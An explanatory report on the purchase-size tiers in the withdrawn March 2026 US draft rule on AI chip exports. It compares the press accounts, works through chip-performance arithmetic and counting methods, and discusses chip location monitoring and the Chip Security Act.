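# The purchase-size tiers in the US draft rule on AI chip exports of March 2026

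## What the draft proposed and how it is known

In early 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, drafted a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". It would have required US permission for almost every export of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, with more demanding conditions for larger purchases. Press reports put the dividing lines at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. BIS sent the draft out for review on 26 February, and the press first reported on it on 5 March. BIS withdrew it on 13 March without publishing it.

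Nearly all public information about the tiers comes from two news stories, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) and a Reuters report by Alper and Nellis. They agree on the outline but differ on several conditions.

| Size of purchase | Reported condition | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | Simplified review, with some exemptions | Bloomberg |
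| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence; exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that keeps them from joining a cluster | Alper and Nellis |
| Over 1,000 chips | Preclearance before a licence application; site visits depending on the case | Bloomberg |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Government-to-government assurances | Alper and Nellis |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible site visits | Alper and Nellis |
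| Over 200,000 chips, owned by one company in one country | Involvement of the host government; security promises and matching investment | Bloomberg |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centres or security guarantees | Alper and Nellis |

Preclearance is US government approval that a buyer would have needed before anyone could apply for an export licence. Government-to-government assurances are formal promises from another government to the United States about how the chips will be protected and used. On a site visit, US export control officials inspect the place where the chips run. The host government is the government of the country where the chips run, which may not be where the buyer has its headquarters. Matching investment is money invested in American AI infrastructure as a condition of receiving chips for use abroad.

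In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the draft. Under the draft, an order of that size would have fallen in the lower half of the middle tier. The British company Nscale plans to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from about 200,000 GB300s, which would have been roughly at the threshold for the top tier if all the chips had counted together.

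### Chips, clusters and licences

An AI chip is a processor that can do a very large number of calculations at the same time, which AI models require both in training and in use. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the two main American suppliers are Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Nvidia's latest chip when the draft leaked was the GB300. One chip can do little of the work a large model requires, so operators link many of them into a cluster that works on one computing job. A thousand chips in one cluster can do work that a thousand chips spread across a hundred unconnected laboratories cannot, so a regulator worried about the most powerful AI systems has reason to count how many chips are in one place or belong to one owner.

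The United States controls these exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy and assigns most of the work to the Commerce Department. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the department's role. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, investigates violations, and can require a licence to send an item abroad, send it on from one foreign country to another, or hand it over within a foreign country. American control therefore continues after a chip is first sold, and a buyer in one country who resells it to a buyer in another may need permission from Washington.

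An export licence is US government permission for a particular export, which BIS grants on application, often with conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the exporter and the buyer meet stated conditions. Suppose a university in a country where the licence requirement applies orders 200 chips. If the seller needs a licence, it applies to BIS and waits to ship while BIS reviews who will use the chips and for what. If an exception covers the sale, the seller can ship once it has checked the conditions, so the university gets its chips sooner. The sale is still subject to export controls, and the seller must answer to BIS if the check was wrong.

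How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends heavily on how BIS reviews applications. It may announce a presumption of denial, which means most applicants can expect a refusal, or it may agree to review each case on its merits. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent switch from the first policy to the second. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed case by case some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, which it would normally have refused before. The conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States.

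The tiers in the March draft applied at this second stage, with the exemptions for small purchases as the main exception. Under the broad licence requirement, nearly every foreign buyer would have needed BIS's approval. The size of the order would then have determined what the buyer, and sometimes the buyer's government, had to do to get it. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, described the plan similarly for Bloomberg, as case-by-case reviews in which the Commerce Department's licensing office would consider several factors, including the computing power each end user wanted.

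### Which countries the draft would have covered

When the draft leaked, exporters already needed licences to ship these chips to about 40 countries. The draft would have extended the requirement to nearly all other countries.

A worldwide licence requirement already existed on paper before the draft, because the Biden administration had included one in its January 2025 rule, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but GAO noted a year later that the text was still legally in effect. Flanagan and colleagues explain that BIS continued to enforce the licence requirement for countries on three lists in its regulations, labelled D:1, D:4 and D:5. The D:5 list covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Separately, a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or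 another D:5 country needed a licence wherever in the world it wanted to install the chips.

In early March 2026, a French company buying 5,000 GB300s for a data centre near Lyon needed no American licence. The French subsidiary of a Chinese company, buying the same number for a nearby site, needed one and could expect a refusal. A company in Saudi Arabia making the same purchase also needed one, and the US government had already made such sales conditional on promises from the Saudi government. The draft would have changed the most for the French company, which would have had to get preclearance and then apply for a licence. Alper and Nellis called the plan a marked departure from the Biden administration's approach, which was based on the premise that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions.

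The draft applied its tiers only to countries not under an arms embargo, and kept existing policy for China and the roughly 20 other embargoed countries. Russia and the other embargoed countries besides China would have stayed under an effective ban. China would have stayed under the January 2026 policy, which allows case-by-case review only for chips below fixed limits on processing power and memory speed. The GB300 exceeds those limits, so a Chinese order for GB300s would still have faced a presumption of denial, regardless of its size.

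The draft that Alper and Nellis saw did not cover the export of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, though the January 2025 rule had restricted them. The near-global reach has not returned since. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule, now in force, restores the licence requirements for the same three lists and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

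### The evidence for the tiers

The official record shows that the draft existed and when it was under review, but contains no chip numbers. Before an American agency publishes a significant rule, it normally sends the text to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA circulates the text to other departments for comment and posts a notice of what it has received, without the text. According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, the entry for the March draft gives a title, an agency, the date of arrival, the date the review ended, and the word "Withdrawn". The publication date is blank, and there is no explanation. The government's public agenda of planned rules added only that BIS meant to rescind parts of the January 2025 rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" in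 its place. No official text has appeared, so press reports about the draft cannot be checked against it.

The draft's content is known from press reports. Bloomberg reported it first, relying on people familiar with the draft, and warned that the rule "could change substantially or be shelved entirely". Alper and Nellis worked from a document that Reuters had seen. A shorter version of their story, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, referred only to "large numbers of chips"; the fuller version gave the figures. A document is in principle better evidence than someone's recollection of one, but Alper and Nellis did not say what kind of document it was, how long it was or when BIS had written it. A summary for officials would be a weaker guide to the conditions than the legal text.

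Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* cites a source familiar with the matter, who said that the draft was 129 pages long and the sixth version from BIS, and that OMB had until the following Thursday to send back the other agencies' comments. The article gives no purchase-size thresholds and credits Bloomberg with the first report of the licence requirement, so it adds little independent support for the tiers.

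If BIS was on its sixth version of the draft, Bloomberg's sources and the Reuters document may have described different versions. Some of the disagreements between the two accounts could then reflect changes in the draft rather than reporting errors. Neither outlet said which version its figures came from, so this is a guess.

Accounts also differ on how far the draft had got. One administration official described it to Axios as a "very, very early set of ideas", and a White House official said that it did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls. But Axios also reported that the draft had left the Commerce Department, which requires the signature of the Secretary, Howard Lutnick. OIRA had also logged it as a final rule, according to a post written at the time on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule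 to OMB*, 2026). The draft was 129 pages long, and departments do not usually send early ideas to OMB at that length or as a final rule. It was most likely a worked-out proposal from one department to which the White House had not agreed.

The government's public statements neither confirmed nor denied the numbers. On the day of the first reports, the Commerce Department acknowledged on X "ongoing internal government discussions about formalizing that approach", referring to the approach behind its chip agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. After the withdrawal, a US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft" and that the discussions reported in the press had been preliminary. Freifeld's story repeated the thresholds of 100,000 and 200,000 chips but took them from the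 same document as before, so it does not count as a second confirmation.

The same caution applies to later commentary. Fudan University's analysis merges the press reports into a single three-tier system and adds many details that neither Bloomberg nor Reuters is known to have found in the draft, such as inspectors reading a data centre's operating logs. These additions are inferences from existing BIS practice and from bills in Congress, and while some may be sound, they are not evidence of what BIS wrote.

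### Where the accounts agree and differ

The two accounts differ first on the unit of count. Bloomberg's figures were for GB300s, according to a summary by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that compared the two reports. Fudan University adds that other chips would have counted by equivalent computing capacity. Alper and Nellis wrote only of "chips". Read literally, their version would treat a thousand old processors like a thousand of the newest, although the newest do many times the work. Bloomberg's version makes better sense as a rule, and it fits Eastland's remark about computing power, but that remark also comes from Bloomberg, so the evidence for the GB300 as the unit comes from one outlet.

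The reports largely agree on small purchases, and both describe lighter treatment below 1,000 chips. According to TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg, these shipments would have faced a fairly streamlined review, with some routes to exemption. Alper and Nellis emphasise the burden. They report that even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have had to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have had to accept software that stopped them from being linked with others into a cluster. These look like the terms of the exemptions that Bloomberg mentioned, though only Reuters reported them. Fudan University takes the exemption to be a licence exception in the technical sense. That is probably right, since BIS can already grant licence exceptions, but Alper and Nellis did not use the term.

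The accounts are hardest to reconcile in the middle of the range. Bloomberg reported one band, in which any buyer of more than 1,000 chips would need preclearance and might receive a site visit, depending on the case. Alper and Nellis, writing for Reuters, reported no preclearance. They reported a threshold of 100,000 chips, with government-to-government assurances attached to purchases up to that size. This threshold is missing from the available summaries of Bloomberg's account. They added that installations of up to 200,000 chips could require visits from US export control officials. Both outlets therefore reported site visits as a possibility rather than a fixed requirement.

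The assurances are somewhat better supported than the purchase-size threshold to which Reuters attached them. Eastland, recalling Bloomberg's earlier reporting, said approval would have depended partly on government-to-government agreements, but didn't tie them to a number of chips. The two outlets may also have seen different parts of one procedure, in which a buyer had to bring the assurances to preclearance, though neither said so.

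The Bloomberg and Reuters reports leave unclear what the draft would require of a firm buying 150,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that the buyer would need preclearance and might get a visit. Reuters also reported a possible visit, but said the assurances apply to firms that want "up to 100,000 chips", which, read literally, could exempt the larger buyer. Because the rule's other demands rise with size, it is more likely that the assurances also applied to larger purchases and that Reuters shortened a longer passage, but the published reports don't confirm this.

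Bloomberg and Reuters both set the top threshold at 200,000 chips and linked it to security promises and investment in American AI infrastructure, but they differ on whether a buyer needed both. According to TrendForce's summary of Bloomberg, Washington would have approved such exports only to allied countries that gave strict security commitments *and* made matching investments, at a ratio the draft left open. The host government would also have had to take part in the approval. In Reuters, Alper and Nellis wrote of investment *or* security guarantees, and did not limit the tier to allies or mention a separate role for the host government. Bloomberg also specified that the threshold applied to chips owned by a single company in one country, which Reuters did not.

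The most important difference between the reports is whether the draft joined its two conditions with "and" or "or". Under Reuters' version, a friendly government with strong security and little capital could have qualified through promises alone, whereas Bloomberg's version would also have required it to invest. Reuters used "or" in its short first story, the full story and its report on the withdrawal, so an editing error is unlikely, though all three rely on one document. Fudan University states that both conditions would have applied, but it was following media reports and had no separate access to the text. The Commerce Department's reference to the Saudi and Emirati agreements gives some official support to the idea that investment was part of the bargain, but it does not show whether a country could have declined to invest and still received its chips.

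## How a purchase would be counted

To apply a threshold of 200,000 chips, an official has to know what counts as one chip and which chips to add together. The unit determines how an order of older or newer processors compares with an order of GB300s, and the rule for adding chips together determines whether a company with several orders or several data centres is making one large purchase or many small ones. Press accounts of the March draft partly explain the unit, but they suggest three different rules for adding chips together.

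### Total processing performance

BIS already had a standard measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP). It had used TPP only weeks before the draft, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), to define which chips could get case-by-case review for China. The formula comes from technical notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) attached to its list entry for advanced chips:

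TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result, and these operations take up most of the computing time in AI models. Manufacturers conventionally count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The formula's result can therefore be calculated by multiplying the operations per second on the chip's datasheet, in trillions, by the bit length.

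The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the formula offsets this. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also advertise speeds with "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed. BIS instead uses the "dense" speeds, which assume no skipping.

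Nvidia's H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. In a technical article on Blackwell Ultra, the GPU inside the GB300, Nvidia gives Hopper's dense speed at 8 bits as 2 petaFLOPS, or 2,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 2,000 by 8 gives a TPP of 16,000, while the unrounded speed of 1,979 trillion gives about 15,800. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which also works out to about 15,800 each. The law firm Pillsbury describes a US tariff on chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, a range that includes the H200, a Hopper chip with the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

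For the GB300's GPU, Nvidia publishes a dense speed of 15 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and 5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits:

- At 4 bits, 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.
- At 8 bits, 5,000 × 8 = 40,000.

Because the highest result counts, the TPP of a GB300 GPU is about 60,000. Nvidia's 4-bit format also attaches a shared 8-bit scaling factor to each block of 16 numbers, but the natural reading is that the bit length is still 4. BIS defines bit length by the inputs to the multiplication, which are the 4-bit numbers.

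It is easy to get this calculation wrong by using a speed that assumes sparsity. Nvidia's product page for the GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, lists 720 petaFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity. Dividing by 72 gives 10 petaFLOPS per GPU and a TPP of 80,000. Notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood give the rack's dense speed as 360 petaFLOPS, or 5 per GPU, which matches Nvidia's article.

One GB300 GPU equals about 3.8 H100s by TPP (60,000 ÷ 15,800). This probably overstates its advantage for training. Lockwood lists the rack's 4-bit speed under inference (running finished models) and its 8-bit speed under training. At 8 bits, a GB300 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s. The original Blackwell GPU had a TPP of 40,000 whether calculated from its 4-bit or 8-bit speed, since Nvidia gives its 4-bit speed as 10 petaFLOPS. Blackwell Ultra raised the 4-bit speed by half without changing the 8-bit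 floating-point speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia reduced speed in some other number formats to achieve this gain.

Whether BIS rated a GB300 at 60,000 or 40,000 TPP could have changed a buyer's tier. If a university consortium ordered 3,000 H100s and BIS converted them into GB300s, the order would equal 790 GB300s at 60,000 TPP each, below the threshold of 1,000, but 1,185 at 40,000. BIS's existing formula supports the 60,000 figure, but no press account describes the draft's conversion method.

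### The thresholds in other units

The name "GB300" can be confusing because Nvidia also sells a GB300 "superchip" that joins two GPUs to one central processor. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore contains 36 superchips. The reported thresholds make most sense as counts of GPUs, which is how buyers describe their orders. If BIS meant superchips, every threshold would be twice as high when counted in GPUs.

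A purchase of 1,000 GPUs at 60,000 TPP each would total 60 million TPP, equivalent to about 3,800 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. It would fill 13.9 racks of 72 GPUs. Nvidia lists a maximum power of 1,400 watts per GPU, so the GPUs alone could draw 1.4 megawatts (MW).

A data centre also needs power for its other processors, its network and its cooling, so the last column of the table uses the planned power per GPU at two sites in Nscale's contract with Microsoft (Nscale, 2025). Nscale plans about 104,000 GB300s on a campus of about 240 MW in Texas, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, and about 23,000 in a 50 MW facility at Loughton in England, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU.

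| GB300 GPUs | TPP | H100 equivalents | Racks of 72 GPUs | Power of the GPUs alone | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 million | 3,800 | 13.9 | 1.4 MW | 2.2 to 2.3 MW |
| 100,000 | 6 billion | 380,000 | 1,389 | 140 MW | 220 to 230 MW |
| 200,000 | 12 billion | 760,000 | 2,778 | 280 MW | 435 to 460 MW |

On the 8-bit comparison, the H100 equivalents would be about 2,500, 250,000 and 510,000.

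The lowest threshold, 1,000 GPUs, is a small installation by industry standards. A buyer of complete 72-GPU racks could install 13, with 936 GPUs in total, and stay below it. A fourteenth rack would bring the total to 1,008. The top threshold is nearly twice the size of Nscale's planned first phase in Texas.

### Why a fixed number of chips ages

Nvidia now releases new data-centre GPUs every year, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The Texas factory that makes the GB300 will produce the Vera Rubin generation next, according to Nvidia's GB300 product page. A threshold measured in GB300s is therefore based on a chip that buyers will soon stop ordering, and BIS would have had to decide how a Rubin GPU compared with it.

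Counting every chip as one would have loosened the rule over time as chips became more powerful. A purchase of 1,000 H100s totals 15.8 million TPP, while 1,000 GB300s total 60 million. If a Rubin GPU had a TPP of 120,000, a hypothetical figure twice that of a GB300, a buyer could get 120 million TPP with 1,000 chips and face the same conditions.

Counting in GB300 equivalents, as Bloomberg's version implies, would have had the opposite effect, because the thresholds would have stayed fixed in computing power and fewer chips would have reached them as chips improved. With the same illustrative Rubin chip, 500 GPUs would have reached the lowest threshold. This happened quickly with the January 2025 rule, which allowed small buyers 26.9 million TPP. The White House had compared that allowance to 1,700 chips, but it covers only about 450 GB300s. A research institute that replaced its chips with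 about the same number of newer ones could therefore move into a stricter tier. BIS could have prevented this by raising the thresholds regularly, but neither Bloomberg nor Reuters is known to have reported a schedule for doing so.

TPP is the most likely basis for such a conversion because BIS already used it, but officials were also considering a cruder method at the time. Three days before the press first reported on the draft, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) described a possible limit on each Chinese company's purchases. AMD's MI325 chips, which have similar capabilities, would have counted towards the same limit. If each H200 or MI325 had counted as one chip, the limit would not have reflected their difference in computing power. The MI325X fits the second range in the tariff that Pillsbury describes, 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, which is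 about a third above the H200's TPP.

TPP does not measure memory capacity or speed, both of which help a chip run large models. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and faster access to it. BIS's January 2026 policy for China sets a separate limit on memory speed, but no one has reported that the March draft's tiers adjust for it.

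### Shipment, installation and ownership

Officials could count chips by shipment, by installation, or by the total that one company owns in one country. Press accounts of the draft include wording that fits each method. Alper and Nellis wrote of "exports of 200,000 chips or more" at the top threshold, but of "installations" of fewer than 1,000 chips and of up to 200,000. For the 100,000-chip threshold, they referred to the number of chips that foreign firms "want". Bloomberg described the top tier in terms of chips that one company owns in a single country.

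A Japanese company with 240,000 GB300s across four data centres in Japan could face very different conditions for the same chips and uses, depending on how officials count them. If its supplier delivers 12 racks (864 GPUs) at a time and officials count each shipment separately, every delivery would fall below 1,000 and get the lightest treatment. Counting by installation would place each data centre, with 60,000 GPUs, in the middle of the range. Counting by ownership would put the company above 200,000, where the conditions are heaviest.

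Some of the differences in wording may come from journalists, who often use "exports", "purchases" and "installations" loosely, whereas a legal text would have had to define them. The wording could also be accurate if BIS used different counts for different purposes. It might have counted by installation for site visits, which concern one place, and by ownership within a country for promises from a government and investment by its companies, which concern the whole country. In that case, each of the Japanese company's data centres could have received a visit as a mid-sized installation while the company as a whole met the conditions for the top tier. This would reconcile most of the reported wording, but no one who saw the draft has confirmed it.

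A count by shipment alone seems the least likely, because a buyer could avoid any threshold by splitting its order. BIS had already written rules against this in January 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule's allowance for small buyers covered everything one recipient received in a calendar year, and some larger allowances applied to each company's total in each country. Whether the March draft used similar methods to add up separate deliveries is unknown.

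A count by installation is harder to avoid but needs a definition of an installation. Two buildings on one campus could count as one or two, and fast fibre connections can let data centres in different towns work together. The November 2026 rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. The reports on the March draft mention no comparable definition, but they do mention software to stop small groups of chips from joining a cluster, so BIS had evidently considered the risk that a buyer would build a large system from small installations.

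Counting chips by owner would keep the total the same even if the chips were divided among several buildings. It can be difficult, though, because one company may own the chips, another the building, and a third may use the computing power. The total would also depend on how older chips were counted. A company that owned 150,000 GB300s and 100,000 H100s would have 250,000 chips if each counted as one, which is above the top threshold. If they were counted by computing power, it would have the equivalent of about 176,000 GB300s, which is below the threshold.

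### A test case: Nscale and Microsoft

Nscale announced its contract with Microsoft, for about 200,000 GB300s, in October 2025. The announcement divides the GPUs among four sites:

| Site | GB300 GPUs | Arrangement | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, United States | 104,000 | Nscale leases the site from Ionic Digital | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker | Not given |
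| Loughton, England | 23,000 | Nscale's own campus | First quarter of 2027 |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | Start Campus data centre | First quarter of 2026 |

The four figures add up to 191,600, slightly below the top threshold. More importantly, delivering chips to Texas is not an export, so a rule on exports would most naturally have left those chips out. The three European sites have 87,600 GPUs in total, which is fewer than 100,000.

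Each European site is in a different country, so if the owner has no other chips in those countries, counting by installation gives the same figures as counting by company and country: 52,000, 23,000 and 12,600. All three are far above 1,000 and far below 200,000. Only a count of the whole contract, including the American site, comes close to the top tier. If each delivery were counted separately, some could have fallen below 1,000.

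The proviso about other chips depends on who owns the GPUs, which Nscale's announcement does not make clear. It says that Nscale will "deliver" the GPUs and provide infrastructure services to Microsoft, which suggests that Nscale or its partners will own the hardware. At Narvik the owner could be the joint venture. BIS might then have treated the venture as a separate company, or attributed its chips to Nscale or Aker and added them to any other chips that company owned in Norway. BIS already looks at a buyer's ultimate parent when it decides whether the buyer is Chinese. The press accounts do not mention whether it would have done the same when calculating the size of a purchase.

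If Microsoft had counted as the owner, the chips at Loughton would have been added to any others it owned in Britain, and the total could have reached a higher tier. Microsoft is also an American company, while Alper and Nellis described the government assurances as a condition for "foreign firms". Read literally, that condition would have applied to Nscale as the buyer of the chips but not to Microsoft as their owner. The reporters may have assumed that buyers abroad would be foreign. Neither outlet is known to have explained how the draft treated American cloud companies with data centres overseas.

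It is also unclear from the reports whether BIS would have counted chips delivered before the rule took effect when it calculated the size of a later order, or started every buyer at zero. Nscale expected to begin supplying capacity from Sines, in Portugal, in early 2026, about when BIS was drafting the rule, and from Loughton a year later. Chips that reached Sines before the rule took effect would have needed no licence at the time.

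How BIS counted successive orders could matter even more at a larger site. Suppose Nscale's Texas campus were in Norway instead. Its first phase of 104,000 GPUs would fall between the thresholds of 100,000 and 200,000. Nscale says the campus could grow from about 240 MW to 700 MW, enough for about 303,000 GPUs at the same power per GPU. The expansion would take the site well into the top tier if BIS added the orders together. But if BIS counted each order separately, Nscale could buy the remaining 199,000 or so GPUs in two orders of about 100,000 each and never reach that tier. No published account of the draft says which method BIS intended, or over what period it would have added orders together.

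## Purchases under 1,000 chips: simplified review and its conditions

Suppose a university in Lyon orders 800 GB300s. The order would fall below the draft's lowest reported threshold however officials counted it. When the draft leaked, the seller needed no US licence for this sale. The draft could have required the seller to apply for one and wait for BIS to finish a simplified review. Alternatively, it could have let the seller ship immediately under an exemption, with conditions that the university would have had to keep meeting for as long as it ran the chips.

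Alper and Nellis reported that even an installation this small could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient's software kept them out of a cluster. The most likely way to reconcile this with the "simplified review" Bloomberg reported is that a small purchase that met both conditions would need no licence, while one that did not would need an application, which would get the simplified review. But neither outlet described the procedure in that order.

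Sellers may also have had to check customers before delivery. Fudan University expects that an exemption would have followed BIS's existing guidance, under which the seller confirms the customer's source of funds, its ultimate owner, and that it was in business before October 2022. Even an honest start-up founded in 2024 would fail the last check, and would presumably have had to apply for a licence.

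### What an exporter can see after the sale

Once the chips are in Lyon, the exporter can check on them by timing their response to a signal, using software on the university's servers, or visiting.

The timing method relies on the speed of light, which limits signals in optical fibre to about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Paris sends a chip a message and gets a reply 6 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of Paris. A chip in Lyon could reply that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, more than 9,000 kilometres away, would take at least 90 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip appear nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that can't be copied out of it. Otherwise, any computer near Paris could reply in its place.

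The location estimate is rough because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell France from China, but not central Singapore from Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia.

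Software on the servers can report which chips are present, whether they are healthy and how hard they are working. But the customer controls the building and the power supply, so when a chip stops reporting, someone has to go and find out whether a technician switched it off for repairs or it is on its way to another country. An inspector on site can compare serial numbers with the sales records, but this only shows which chips are there on the day of the visit. None of these methods reliably shows who is using the chips over the internet, so they might not detect a Chinese company renting time on the Lyon machines, which would stay in place.

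Nvidia already had a tool for some of this when BIS was writing the draft. It had announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own chips. The tool uses server reports and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about half the number in Nscale's contract with Microsoft. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after shipment to check that the chips are still there.

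BIS audits, which the draft's monitoring condition might have needed, are now an explicit purpose of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. It has also not explained whether customers must install the tool on older equipment, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The report cautions that the tool is neither a GPS locator built into the chip nor a remote off switch. The March draft would have covered the Lyon buyer, but Nvidia's announcement does not, because a university that runs its own chips is not a neocloud.

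### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a monitoring requirement that doesn't depend on the size of the purchase. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A July 2025 text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods: periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, certifications that all the chips are accounted for, location checks by signal through a trusted server, or other methods that the Commerce Department approves. Only American companies and subsidiaries that operate the chips and keep continuous control of them can provide these certifications. Microsoft could certify its own data centre in France, but a university that operates its own machines would have to use audits, signals or another approved method.

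The industry has disputed whether the signal checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Foster was recalling conversations that left no written record, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require location checks from a whole class of customers is better evidence that the checks would work, at least for customers who cooperate.

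On 26 March 2026, thirteen days after BIS withdrew its draft, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters quoted in the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* said the bill implemented the location checks recommended in President Trump's AI Action Plan. BIS had named its draft after the same plan, so the draft's monitoring condition probably came from the plan too.

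By late August the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence policy act (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In the House, Huizenga proposed a version that begins with a government assessment of the possible methods (2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, and that the act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of 5 December Congress has not passed the defence bill. If it does, the Lyon university could have its 800 chips monitored without getting an exemption in return.

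### What a limit on linking could mean

The second condition is harder to interpret, because the GB300 is built to be linked. Inside a rack, 72 GPUs connect through Nvidia's NVLink cables and switches, and software can treat them almost as one large processor. Each GPU can exchange about 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink, counting both directions. It connects to other racks through a network card and InfiniBand or Ethernet cables, at about 0.2 terabytes a second. Training a large model across racks works well at that speed if engineers divide the work so that the heaviest traffic stays inside each rack.

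Alper and Nellis wrote only that the chips must not link to "other chips", which might mean any other chip, any chip outside the rack, or any chip outside the purchase. If the university bought its 800 GPUs as eleven racks and one eight-GPU server, it could link none of them, only those in the same rack, or all 800, depending on the reading.

The university's 800 GB300s would be roughly as fast as the whole cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. One GB300 is about as fast as 2.5 H800s at 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for most of the work. The times below assume that the chips run as efficiently as DeepSeek's did.

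| Reading of the condition | Largest group of linked GPUs | Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training |
|---|---|---|
| No links between chips | 1 | Impractical, since the model does not fit in one GPU's memory |
| Links only inside a rack | 72 | About 21 months |
| Links only inside the purchase | 800 | About 2 months |

The first reading is hard to believe because it would disable the product's main feature. The second would stop the university from training a large model in any useful time but leave most of its research unaffected. The third would barely affect the university at first, and would still stop a buyer from combining several small exempt purchases into one large machine. It also fits the words "other chips" fairly well. But it would let 800 GPUs work together as a cluster, so if BIS meant to prevent clusters altogether, it must have meant a limit closer to the level of a rack.

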